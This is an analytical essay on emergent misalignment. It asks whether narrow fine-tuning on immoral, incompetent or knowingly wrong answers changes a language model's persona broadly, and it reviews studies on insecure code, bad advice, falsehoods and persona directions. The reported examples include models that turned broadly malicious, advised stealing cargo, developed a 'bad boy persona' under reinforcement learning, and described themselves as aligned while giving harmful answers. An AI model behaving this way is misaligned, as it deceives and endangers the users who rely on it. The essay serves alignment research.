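1. Human text records what people do and what others think of them. A model that learns to continue this text learns to simulate many kinds of people and fictional characters.
2. Each fine-tuning example is evidence about which character the assistant is. Training makes characters who would give that reply more probable, and other characters less probable.
3. The resulting character shapes the model's answers on every subject, including subjects absent from the examples.
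4. Among people, an immoral act reveals more than a moral one, and a success reveals more than a failure.
5. So narrow immoral training should change a model more broadly than narrow moral training, and narrow competent training should change it more broadly than narrow incompetent training.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) defends the claims about personas in steps 1 to 3. Nobody seems to have published the prediction about ability in step 5. The paper mostly attributes strange mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", to the limits of the underlying model, much as a character in a novel can get a fact wrong because the novelist didn't know it.

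*The Persona Selection Model* describes step 2 as updating on evidence. In symbols,

p(c | examples) ∝ p(c) × p(reply₁ | request₁, c) × p(reply₂ | request₂, c) × …,

where c is a character and ∝ means "is proportional to". An observer who hears that Anna cheated uses the same rule in the category account, except that the observer chooses between two kinds of people and the model has a whole cast of characters.

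The request in a training example matters as much as the reply. Marks and colleagues compare this to raising a child, who learns to bully when praised for bullying but learns to act when praised for playing a bully in a school play. They use the same reasoning to explain why training a model on insecure code did little harm when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code.

### Conduct or judgment

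Step 4 could be true of a model in two ways. On the behavior reading, a model might learn from descriptions of what people do which acts tend to go together in the same person. On the observer reading, it might instead learn which traits observers infer from an act, since text such as gossip, reviews and job references also shows what people think of each other.

Marks and colleagues mostly use the behavior reading. They explain emergent misalignment by saying that someone who plants security holes is more likely than other people to want to cause harm. They also cite a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, saying, for example, that the United States had 38 states. That example fits the behavior reading well because real writers of the period used those names and described the world as it was then, and this connection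 doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of character.

Admiration for Nazis is harder to explain this way. Most insecure code presumably comes from programmers who were careless or in a hurry, and few of them admire Nazis. A character who sabotages a beginner's program and also wants AIs to enslave humanity sounds more like a comic-book villain. But comic books are text too, and their authors invent villains who match readers' ideas of bad people. A model could therefore absorb observers' beliefs by learning how fictional people behave.

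Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, found that one model's internal representation of traits closely resembles human impressions. They used volunteers' ratings of 2,000 fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave" to find which traits people think go together. They then had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, act out both ends of 385 such scales, and recorded how its internal activity differed between the two. The relations between traits in the model correlated at 0.77 with those in the human ratings. Two main dimensions of the model's representation corresponded to social warmth and intellectual competence. Some of the match came from naming famous characters in the prompts. On a smaller set of 220 traits, the correlation was 0.78 with names and 0.64 without.

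This makes the observer reading plausible, but it can't show an asymmetry. A correlation between two traits is the same in both directions, so it can show that clever people also seem curious, but not that a clever act counts for more than a stupid one. The ratings also can't distinguish between the two readings, because fictional characters have no behavior outside the text.

The two readings make different predictions where observers are wrong. If observers overestimate how consistent people are, as *Correspondence Bias* suggests, the observer reading should predict broader effects from every kind of training. A more specific test would use a false stereotype. Suppose people think good spellers are also good at math, but the two skills are unrelated. Training a model to spell carefully would improve its math under the observer reading but not under the behavior reading.

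The following table sets out what each reading predicts if we take step 4 at face value.

| Training examples | Behavior reading | Observer reading |
|---|---|---|
| Immoral | Broad, as far as people who deceive in one setting also deceive in others | Very broad, because one bad act can mark someone as a bad person |
| Moral | Narrow, because dishonest people also behave well most of the time | Narrow, because a good act could have a selfish motive |
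| Competent | Broad across skills that really go together, if the feats are rare | Broad across skills that people think go together, if the feats are impressive |
| Incompetent | Narrow if the tasks are hard, broad if nearly everyone can do them | Narrow if observers can find an excuse, broad if they can't |

If fine-tuned models judge ability as human observers do, they should give success more weight than failure when judging intelligence but not when judging efficiency, as Rusconi and colleagues found in people. Training on brilliant proofs might therefore have broader effects than training on tidy, punctual work.

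### Thousands of examples that all agree

According to the category account, the difference in weight between successes and failures fades when a long description contains only successes or only failures. Fine-tuning sets usually contain thousands of replies that are all good or all bad, so the weight of each example should matter much less.

Once the examples have settled what kind of character the assistant is, the size of the change depends on where it started. Let π be the initial probability that the assistant is an able character. Let s be how often able characters succeed at tasks in a new subject, and u how often unable characters do. The expected success rate before training is πs + (1 − π)u. A long run of successes moves it to s and a long run of failures moves it to u, so

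rise after competent training = (1 − π)(s − u)

fall after incompetent training = π(s − u).

The rise and the fall no longer depend on the likelihood ratios, so they are equal if π is 0.5, however much more informative each success was than each failure. But developers have already trained modern assistants to be capable and well behaved, which suggests a higher π. If π is 0.95, and s and u are 50% and 3% as for the hard problem in the invented exam, incompetent training lowers the success rate by about 45 percentage points and competent training raises it by about 2.

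The same calculation applies to honesty, where immoral training can change the model far more than moral training can. On these assumptions, bad examples should have the broader effect in both domains. Step 5 would be wrong about ability and right about morality, though for a reason that has little to do with how people weigh immoral acts.

The ability reversal could return if the model starts out as a weak performer. If π is 0.1, competent training has nine times the effect of incompetent training. This might apply to a model that has learned to continue text but not yet to be an assistant, or to an assistant told to play a struggling student. In a mid-2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, Evans made a similar prediction about conduct. He expects the effects of narrow ethical training to spread to other subjects if the model starts out misaligned.

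Fine-tuning only roughly resembles this kind of updating, and developers often stop well before a model has learned everything it could from the examples. The weight of each example might therefore still affect how quickly the model changes. A researcher looking for the reversal should probably test the model after the first few dozen examples as well as at the end of training.

A mixed training set seems closer to the human experiments, but a model doesn't have to combine the evidence into one overall impression. Evans described a model fine-tuned on recipes in which only the seafood dishes contained undisclosed harmful ingredients. It behaved normally on most subjects but misbehaved when a question involved the sea. It suggested freelancing as a way to make money quickly, but stealing cargo from ships when the question specified the maritime industry. In a human experiment, someone who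 has to rate Anna's honesty on a single scale can't give separate scores for exams and wallets. To make a model weigh successes against failures in the same way, an experimenter would have to mix them so that nothing in the request predicts which will follow.

### Assistants seldom make basic errors

Task difficulty also makes the reversal less likely in models, because failure is stronger evidence than success on easy tasks. Today's assistants answer most ordinary questions correctly, so a wrong answer reveals far more about the character behind it than another correct one does.

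A basic error may also suggest dishonesty rather than low ability. This is one possible reason fine-tuning on each of Wang and colleagues' sets of incorrect advice caused broad misalignment.

An experimenter could try to make successes informative by choosing problems the assistant usually fails. But a character can't reliably perform better than the model that simulates it. If C is the character's ability and M is the model's, then

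P ≤ min(C, M),

where P is again the level of one performance. Training on brilliant answers might raise C, but this helps on other subjects only if C was below M to start with. Training on stupid answers can lower C however high M is. Someone who reads about Ben has no such problem, because imagining a brilliant mathematician doesn't require solving the problem.

The way researchers count errors may also make bad training appear to have a larger effect than good training. Evans points out that models can be misaligned in many ways, while developers want one specific kind of alignment. A test that counts any misalignment will detect a shift toward any of these bad characters. Similarly, most questions have many wrong answers and few right ones, so an unspecific decline in quality is easier to cause than a general improvement.

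### Able characters vary more

People may believe that able individuals can perform at any level, while unable ones can only perform poorly. This belief makes success good evidence of ability, but it also makes an able person's next performance hard to predict. A model that imitates it should simulate an able character who sometimes fails and an unable character who fails consistently. Fine-tuning on competent answers could therefore improve a model's best answers without raising the average much, while fine-tuning on incompetent answers would lower both. An experiment that samples only one answer per question might miss this difference.

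For morality, the schema implies the opposite. An honest character should behave well everywhere, while a dishonest one should misbehave only some of the time. The GPT-4o model trained on insecure code fits this pattern, since it gave misaligned answers to only about 20% of the chosen questions. But partial learning would also produce occasional misbehavior, so that figure is weak evidence that the model picked up the schema.

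### The broad solution may be easier to learn

The breadth of emergent misalignment might come from the training process rather than from anything models learned about people. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that models can learn to misbehave on one subject only, but that general misbehavior is a more stable and efficient solution.

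In an early version of these experiments, a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. To keep the misbehavior narrow, the researchers had to penalize changes in its behavior on other subjects. The penalized model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. When they removed the penalty and continued training, it became broadly misaligned. The broad solution fitted the medical examples more closely with a smaller change to the model, and it deteriorated less when the researchers added random noise.

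One conjecture is that a model giving bad advice only on medical questions has to classify each question as medical or not. If the classification is uncertain, as it might be for a question about sunscreen, the model will split its probability between good and bad advice, and training penalizes the split. A model that gives bad advice about everything avoids this penalty.

Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't easily prevent broad misalignment, which appeared even when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the training set. With twelve good examples for each bad one, the broad misalignment disappeared, but so did most of the bad medical advice, which the model gave less than 5% of the time. This looks like the negativity effect, where a few bad acts outweigh many good ones in a description of a person, but the good advice was probably close to what the assistant would have said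 anyway, so it taught the model little.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that models generally became more misaligned the better they fitted the narrow examples. None of the several learning-rate schedules tested led to a clearly narrower solution at a similar fit.

On the optimizer account, a training set has broad effects if it requires a large change and one general adjustment can produce that change. Moral and competent replies usually require little change, since the assistant would already give similar ones. Even when competent replies do require a change, there may be no general adjustment that produces it. One adjustment could plausibly make a model worse at both chess and law, but it couldn't supply the missing knowledge of both. The account therefore also predicts that incompetent training will have broader effects than competent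 training.

The optimizer account and the persona account may describe the same thing at different levels. Soligo and colleagues' comparison doesn't explain why general misalignment is such an easy solution. Evans told Qureshi that an assistant who is malicious about Python and ethical about everything else would be a very odd character who hardly appears in the text models learn from. If so, learned patterns of human character could make general misalignment the easy solution.

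### Shared tokens and training contexts

A chat model receives every request inside a template of standard text, which may include a line stating what assistant it is. *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization*, by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, offers another explanation for why a trained behavior spreads to unrelated questions. It proposes that fine-tuning ties the behavior to the template text, which surrounds those questions too.

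They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B after training it to give wrong financial advice. Its alignment score on general questions was 40.8 out of 100. They then replaced only the model's internal record of the text before the user's question with the original model's record, and the score rose to 90.4. In a separate test on a Qwen model, small random changes to the text before the question raised the average score from 39.7 to 73.2, while similar changes to the question lowered it slightly.

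If this is the whole explanation, all four kinds of training should spread about equally once the model has learned them equally well, whether the examples are good or bad. Zhao and colleagues also devised a training method that limits changes to the shared text. It reduced the unwanted spread of declining to answer, using tools and refusing requests by 54.3% on average. None of these behaviors is immoral, so at least some broad generalization has nothing to do with bad character. The experiment doesn't rule out personas, though, because text that introduces the assistant is a natural place for a model to represent who the assistant is.

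Several of the same researchers developed that idea in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026), which suggests that a default assistant persona influences a model's behavior even when the model is instructed to play someone else. The effects of training that changes the default persona should therefore spread widely, while the effects of changing only a special role should mostly stay within that role.

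To test this, researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four behaviors, such as mentioning goblins and agreeing with users' wrong answers. They repeated the training under 15 different instructions, producing 120 fine-tuned models. The further an instruction moved the original model from its default persona, the more the trained behavior stayed confined to that instruction. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

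The researchers also changed the distance directly. The rate of agreeing with wrong answers was 26 percentage points higher under a "playful" instruction than under others. When they first trained the playful role to respond like the default assistant, the gap fell to about 6 points.

These experiments measured how far trained behavior spreads from one set of instructions to another, while breadth refers to spread across subjects. They still suggest that a comparison of moral, immoral, competent and incompetent training should use the same instructions throughout. If an experimenter trained incompetence in a "confused student" role and competence in the default role, competence might spread further because of the roles, and the experimenter could mistake this for the ability reversal.

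### How far a persona reaches

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to their training examples. For 822 ordinary prompts, they measured how far the original model's internal representation of each prompt was from its representation of the training examples. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When the researchers instead told a model to act evil, harmfulness showed no trend with distance. These results suggest that fine-tuning doesn't simply replace the assistant with a villain, which should appear whatever the prompt.

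The form of the examples mattered too. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%, even though the content stayed the same. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) similarly reports that misalignment transfers more readily between subjects than between kinds of task. A model trained to be a bad tutor in one subject was also a bad tutor in others, but a model trained to write bad critiques misbehaved less as a tutor.

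These results count against a complete change of character. They are compatible with a persona whose influence depends on context, and *The Persona Selection Model* explicitly allows for a range of personas instead of one consistent character. But a persona account this flexible could fit almost any result. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) gives another reason for caution, because some models in the study produced both harmful answers and descriptions of themselves as aligned.

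The best evidence that personas play some causal role comes from an experiment by Nadaf. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had a model process the same replies as if a reckless or a cautious speaker had written them, and used the difference to identify a small set of internal directions. Blocking those directions during training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while blocking random directions had no such effect. Adding the identified directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so the experiment doesn't show that personas turn narrow learning into broad learning.

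Moral and ability training may also affect different parts of a model's behavior. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, four families of models trained on insecure code showed no detectable loss on a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. If the models had generalized from flawed code to general incompetence, they should have scored worse. The test is a narrow measure of ability, though, and the models might still have become more careless at programming or writing.

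### Comparing breadth fairly

A comparison of the four conditions would be misleading if the models learned some examples better than others. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, offer a way to correct for this. They trained five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users excessively, and measured how often the behavior appeared in the training subject and in other subjects. The two rates approximately followed

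Φ⁻¹(rate in another subject) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the same line.

Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. A model that shows the behavior in 50% of its answers on the training subject would show it in about 31% of answers on the other subject, and a model that shows it in 90% on the training subject would show it in about 61% on the other. A researcher who looked only at the other subject would conclude that the second model generalizes twice as broadly, even though the behavior's tendency to spread is the same in both. The researcher would need to check whether competent and incompetent training follow different lines.

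Mukherjee and colleagues found that behaviors do differ in how far they spread beyond the training subject. Flattery was nearly as common in new subjects as in the training subject, while unsafe advice spread less completely. Flattery is no more immoral than dangerous medical advice, so how far a behavior spreads doesn't simply increase with how immoral it is. Training only the last three layers of a model also made unsafe advice spread less than training only the first three, even with the same examples. What the examples reveal about a character therefore can't be the only influence on how far a behavior spreads.

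*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing studies can't settle which explanation is right, because each explanation rests on a different combination of data, models and training methods. Its benchmark compares eight kinds of misbehavior under one procedure and measures loss of capability separately, so that it isn't mistaken for misalignment. An experiment on the ability reversal would have to measure capability as a result in its own right, including gains as well as losses.

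The comparison would also have to match the examples for superficial features such as length. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that models seemed to recover quickly from misalignment after a little good training, but most of this recovery disappeared once the researchers controlled for reply length. Expert answers are often longer than ignorant ones, so without matching, researchers could mistake the spread of long replies for the spread of competence.

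## Whether wrong answers teach a model incompetence or dishonesty

Wrong answers are the obvious examples of incompetence to use in a comparison of moral, immoral, competent and incompetent training, but they may teach a model dishonesty instead. A model that can say where the Eiffel Tower is doesn't forget the location when a researcher trains it to answer "Madrid". It may learn to play someone who gives false answers to people who trust them, in which case the examples belong with the immoral ones. If their effects spread widely, the researcher might conclude that failures of ability have broad effects on models, when the experiment had measured the effects of dishonesty.

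Someone who gives a wrong answer is unable if they can't produce the right one, and knowingly wrong if they can. Saying that a language model "knows" or "believes" something is shorthand for saying that it gives a true statement more probability than a false one in some test, or that its internal activity distinguishes the two. A model can be knowingly wrong in this sense without having a plan. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that ordinary fine-tuning shapes a model's actions rather than its beliefs, so training a model to lie more often may produce little more than a reflex.

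### Errors that can't be honest mistakes

In the invented exam from the discussion of rarity, failure on an easy problem was strong evidence of low ability, but the only students considered were able or unable. Suppose some students also know the answers and want to mislead. They answer 90% of questions wrong at every level of difficulty, while sincere but badly informed students get 80% of obscure questions wrong and only 1% of very easy ones. A wrong answer then favors deception over ignorance by only 9 to 8 if the question is obscure, but by 90 to 1 if it is very easy, such as one about the Eiffel Tower.

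A long series of wrong answers is suspicious even if each one looks like an ordinary mistake. Someone who guesses at 20 true-or-false questions has about one chance in a million of getting them all wrong, so anyone who misses all 20 almost certainly knows the answers. Training sets of wrong answers tend to be this consistently wrong, because the researchers who build them ask for wrong answers and often discard any that turn out to be right.

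### Five levels of wrongness

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, tested whether models become misaligned when they learn to assert things they don't believe. Chen and colleagues had found in *Persona Vectors* (2025) that training a model on math problems with invalid solutions made it more inclined toward evil. *Knowingly Wrong* extended this work, using five levels of mistakes instead of two, and trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. The trivia questions came from Obvious Lies, a set of questions with confident, clearly false answers that Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Conditional misalignment*.

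The model wrote wrong answers on request, then rewrote each one three times to make it worse. GPT-4.1-mini rated how wrong each version was from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the versions into five levels. In one example, from a smaller Qwen model, the right answer to a math problem was 108. The mildest version set up the calculation correctly but gave 110, while the worst misread the numbers in the problem and gave 240. For the location of the Eiffel Tower, the mildest answer was Madrid, the middle one was London, and the worst had the tower floating in the Gulf of Mexico. It's hard to see why London is more wrong than Madrid, so neighboring levels may not differ much.

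The model gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions after training on the mildest math errors and to more than 60% after training on the worst. Misalignment also rose with wrongness in the other three subjects. Within each subject, the correlation between the original model's disbelief in the training answers and its misalignment after training was above 0.8 on one set of questions and above 0.7 on another. But with only five levels of wrongness per subject, almost anything that increases with wrongness would correlate highly with misalignment.

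The models kept most of their general knowledge. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, hardly changed, apart from small losses at some levels of trivia. Training on cooking errors made the model somewhat worse at following instructions. Unlike misalignment, neither loss grew steadily as the training answers became more wrong.

When the trained models answered in their own words, their answers were about as wrong as the ones they had learned from. But on multiple-choice questions, they still gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that this internal inconsistency causes the misalignment.

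The models may have kept preferring the true option on multiple-choice questions simply because their training examples were all free answers. Trained behavior often carries over poorly to a different format, as Li and colleagues found when they rewrote advice as code. The multiple-choice study also used a truthfulness probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true. After the model's training, the probe had more trouble telling the truth from the kind of falsehood the model had been trained to give, so some of the model's beliefs may have changed.

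The model's internal activity also shifted toward dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism, and it shifted further the more wrong the answers were. This fits the idea that the model learned to play a liar. But the researchers measured only five other traits: evil, callousness, manipulativeness, sycophancy and hallucination. They might have missed a shift toward a confused or slow-witted character.

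### Are crude errors just more revealing?

If the category account applies to models, the worst answers should change a model most because they are the most diagnostic, whether or not the model disbelieves them. The five levels can't distinguish this explanation from one based on disbelief, because the original model also found the cruder answers less credible.

The two readings may not be far apart, however. Hardly anyone sincerely believes that the Eiffel Tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico, so anyone who says it does is joking or lying. On either reading, then, training a model on such crude errors mostly teaches insincerity and is a poor test of incompetence.

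OpenAI's experiments count against the simplest version of the rival reading, that cruder errors always do more damage. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, math and car maintenance. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obvious errors were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer caused broad misalignment, slightly more with the subtle errors, while fine-tuning on correct answers caused none.

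That small difference may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted satirical or absurd answers as incoherent rather than misaligned, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of them. Still, there is no sign that obvious errors had the larger effect. A subtle error in medical advice may even suggest a more dangerous character, because a patient might act on it.

Wang and colleagues also found signs of insincerity inside the models. The ten internal components that most strongly produced misaligned answers included the toxic persona and several components related to sarcasm. One of these was active in long passages of sarcastic bad advice, and another in sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense. Strengthening the toxic persona led the model to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, whereas strengthening a component for sarcasm and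 satire produced factual errors. So at least some of the wrong answers seem to come from characters who don't mean what they say. The search can't rule out an ignorant character, though, because the researchers were looking for components that produce misalignment, and a component for ignorance might not produce it.

### The same false fact in two versions

A better test of the belief account keeps the falsehood the same and changes how credible it is. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose 12 facts that the original model clearly believed, such as the result of the Brexit referendum, and generated two sets of false answers for each. For one set, they told the model to answer incorrectly, based on a false claim (for example, that Remain had won), and never to admit that the claim was false. For the other, they described a world in which the claim was true, with its consequences, and told the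 model that it knew the claim was true. They removed these instructions before training, so the model learned only from the questions and answers.

The coherent story misaligned the model less than the instruction to assert a falsehood did. This held for all 12 facts on one set of test questions and for 11 on the other, where the two versions of a fact about mitochondria tied. We would expect this if the story taught a sincere mistake, since someone who really thinks Britain never left the European Union will answer many questions wrongly without deceiving anyone.

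The difference was largest for the facts about Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, and almost disappeared for a few about politics and news. Perhaps it is harder to be sincerely wrong about things children learn in school, although 12 facts are too few to establish that.

The researchers also used the probe to measure how strongly each model still represented the true fact after training. Among the models trained on instructed falsehoods, this surviving belief correlated with misalignment at 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on the other. But surviving belief can't fully explain the misalignment. Pluto caused more than its surviving belief predicted, and where the two kinds of training left similar amounts of belief in the truth, the instructed falsehoods still tended to cause more.

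One possible reason is that the instructed answers carried traces of the instruction. A simple classifier that only counted words could tell the two kinds of answer apart 89% of the time, though it did little better than chance on facts it hadn't seen. There may be subtler traces too. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* discusses subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's misalignment from text that looks harmless. In those experiments, the two models start as copies of each other. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues had a similar setup, because they trained the model on answers it had written itself when instructed to mislead.

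Such traces can't explain every case of misalignment from wrong answers. Wang and colleagues also trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. When inaccurate answers earned high scores, the model became broadly misaligned without copying anything from a model told to lie. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned playing another character, such as a "bad boy persona". An ignorant character would also have earned high scores, but the broad misalignment suggests that training often produced a malicious one instead.

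Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers it had written itself, with an instruction in every example saying that the model answers trivia wrongly and handles everything else truthfully and helpfully. Training with such an instruction usually leaves a model's answers to standard test questions aligned. But when the same instruction appeared in the test, 11.6% of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, even though the instruction called for truthful and helpful answers to them. An instruction to give *right* answers to trivia produced no misalignment. So permission to be wrong about trivia seems to confine the misalignment to certain contexts without getting rid of it.

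Strong prior learning may matter even when a model could not be lying. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* includes an experiment with a small model trained from scratch on made-up sequences of symbols. Each task had two consistent ways of answering, and the researchers arbitrarily called one of them aligned. They first trained the model to answer the aligned way everywhere, then to answer the other way on a single task in one setting. The better the model had originally learned a task, the more the switch spread to other settings.

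This resembles the finding that training against a strong belief does more damage, but the answers here were not true, false or harmful. Overturning something a model has learned well may therefore have broad effects for reasons unrelated to honesty. The comparison covered only six tasks, and it is not yet known whether anything similar happens in large models.

### Wrong advice that lowers knowledge scores

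Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, found almost the opposite of what Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found. They trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on OpenAI's incorrect advice. The models scored lower on MMLU across subject areas but showed almost no misalignment. The researchers also had GPT-5 answer the same kinds of questions as an openly evil assistant. Training on those replies caused much more misalignment and hardly changed the MMLU scores.

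Wrong advice seemed to make the models less able, while evil replies seemed to make them less moral. But the evil replies weren't necessarily wrong. In one example, a user asks whether ankle pain after cold showers could be a sign of poor circulation. The evil assistant replies that it could well be poor circulation, inflammation or nerve trouble, then urges the user to let it get worse. The medical content is reasonable, so a model could learn the malice without learning anything false. It's also unsurprising that replies written to be overtly malicious produced more malice than replies that were merely wrong.

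It is harder to explain why the wrong advice caused so little misalignment. The small size of the models can't be the reason. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained OLMo 3 7B on the same collection of wrong advice, and after training on the career advice, about 45% of its answers were misaligned. Every other model they tried also became misaligned, including Llama and Qwen models of the same sizes as those Su and colleagues used.

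The scoring probably explains part of the difference. Su and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed clear intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or plainly unethical acts, and they excluded answers that were merely incorrect. Paulo and colleagues rated answers on a more general scale of alignment, and found the most misalignment on questions about safety and harm, which often ask for advice. A model that had only become a bad adviser could therefore score badly on that scale but pass Su and colleagues' stricter test. But scoring can't explain the whole difference, since Wang and colleagues also used a strict definition and still found broad misalignment in GPT-4o.

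The amount of training may matter too. Su and colleagues went through the data three times in batches of two, or about 9,000 updates for 6,000 examples. Paulo and colleagues went through it once in batches of 16, or about 370 updates. The heavier training might have replaced what the models knew, while the lighter training left it in place alongside the false answers. If models become misaligned because they still believe the true answers while giving false ones, this could explain why Su and colleagues' models lost knowledge but behaved fairly well. Measuring the models' beliefs with a truthfulness probe would test this.

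A lower MMLU score could also mean that the models had become reluctant to give right answers. Each question has four options, so a model that knew nothing would score about 25%. A score well below that would suggest that the model recognized the right answers and avoided them. Above 25%, the score alone doesn't show whether a model has lost knowledge or has developed a habit of sometimes answering wrongly.

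Paulo and colleagues also estimated how much each example of bad advice contributed to misalignment, then checked the estimates by retraining the model on selected examples. Training on one selected 5% of the data produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while a different 5% produced only about 20%. The harmfulness of the examples, as rated by a separate classifier, explained only part of the difference.

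The probability the model assigned to an example didn't predict the example's influence well. This is evidence against the belief account, because a model that disbelieves a wrong answer should assign it a low probability. But it is only slight evidence, because the measure covers the wording of the whole answer, and an unusual phrase can make a true answer improbable.

### Mixtures of right and wrong answers

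Even an incompetent person gets some things right, so a mixture of right and wrong answers should look more like incompetence than an unbroken run of errors, especially if the questions don't predict which answers will be wrong. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on such mixtures, each with 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only once 75% of the answers were insecure.

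A programmer whose code is insecure half the time is probably careless, and a model trained on a similar mixture stayed aligned on the test. A health adviser who is wrong a quarter of the time might also be careless, yet that mixture caused some misalignment. This difference may not be strong evidence about character, because insecure code had a weaker effect than bad advice even when all the examples were bad. In both subjects, the toxic persona also became noticeably more active when only 5% of the answers were bad, before any misaligned answers appeared.

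A model can also score well on ordinary questions despite having learned to behave badly elsewhere. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. But when they asked it to fill in its answer as Python code, 22.3% of answers were misaligned after training with 20% insecure code, and 25.0% after training with 90%. The model behaved well in ordinary conversation and badly when a question looked like a programming task, so it hadn't become a mediocre assistant in general. The type of request in this mixture predicted which kind of reply would follow, which makes the mixture less like incompetence than the mixtures of good and bad code.

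Right answers seem to count as evidence in themselves. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) reports that correcting a quarter of the bad answers in a medical training set reduced misaligned answers from 28.5% to 19.5%, while deleting the same answers barely helped.

Better examples of incompetence would place errors where a sincere but limited person would make them. The researcher could use mistakes the model makes when trying to answer correctly, mostly on hard questions, and keep the answers to easy questions right. Some answers could be presented as guesses, since people who lack an ability don't always sound confident. The researcher would also have to check that the model lacked the knowledge to answer correctly, for example by asking the same question in several ways or offering the right answer as an option.

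Such data would also teach the model less if it already makes these mistakes, so a narrow effect wouldn't show that failure is uninformative about ability. A researcher could instead teach the model a coherent false story, but that produces a misinformed character rather than an unskilled one. To make a model unskilled, a researcher might have to remove an ability it already has and confirm that no change of instructions or format restores it.

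### How people connect immorality and inability

People partly infer ability from character, and character from ability. *If Immoral Then Unable* (2026) reports four experiments with 1,418 participants, in which immoral acts lowered judgments of a person's ability more than incompetent acts lowered judgments of their morality. The difference was larger for extreme acts than for moderate ones. But moral acts raised judgments of ability about as much as competent acts raised judgments of morality. Immoral acts also seemed more threatening than incompetent ones, which partly explained the effect.

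Stellar and Willer (2018), in *Unethical and Inept?*, had earlier found that people infer incompetence from immorality without thinking they should. In a pilot study, about 80% of participants said that immoral behavior in private life reveals nothing about someone's competence at work. But in a study that divided 490 students into four groups, one group read about people who had stolen, neglected a parent or cheated on a spouse, and rated their job competence at 4.57 out of 10. Another group read about people who had behaved well in similar situations, and rated theirs at 7.40.

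The other two groups help show how far an impression of ability spreads. One read about people who had failed to learn a skill outside work, such as swimming or painting, and the other about people who had learned it quickly. They rated these people's job competence at 6.29 and 6.63 respectively, a difference too small to be reliable. So immorality at home affected judgments of someone's work much more than failure at a hobby did. However, the acts weren't equally extreme, and learning to swim quickly is not an exceptional achievement.

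In another study, 150 students rated someone who had supposedly taken part in an earlier experiment. Cheating lowered the person's rated competence as a student and employee from 5.14 to 4.13 on a seven-point scale, while refusing a chance to cheat left it almost unchanged at 5.18. Cheating had its largest effects on ratings of social skills such as working in a team, although it may also suggest that someone can't do the task honestly. In a later experiment, the effect disappeared when participants learned that the person was highly socially intelligent. Stellar and Willer therefore argue that people see immoral acts as a sign of poor social intelligence.

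If a model reproduced these judgments, training it on immoral replies should make it less competent, especially with people. Su and colleagues found that their evil models kept their general knowledge, as measured by MMLU. This doesn't rule out such an effect, because MMLU tests facts, while Stellar and Willer's participants mainly doubted the cheat's social skills. A fairer test would measure whether an evil model had become worse at mediating a dispute or leading a team, even when instructed to do it well.

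The asymmetry in *'If Immoral Then Unable'* also implies that incompetence should do little damage to someone's moral reputation. Training a model on wrong answers often causes immoral behavior, which conflicts with that pattern if we count the wrong answers as incompetence, but not if we count them as dishonesty.

The pattern may also depend on the person's job. In *The Limits of the Primacy of Morality Hypothesis*, Stasiuk, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2023) had 413 people read about a financial advisor, a car mechanic or a physician who either solved a client's problem or made a mistake. Participants rated the experts who made a mistake as less moral, even though they had read that each expert examined the client's situation carefully, which should have ruled out simple neglect.

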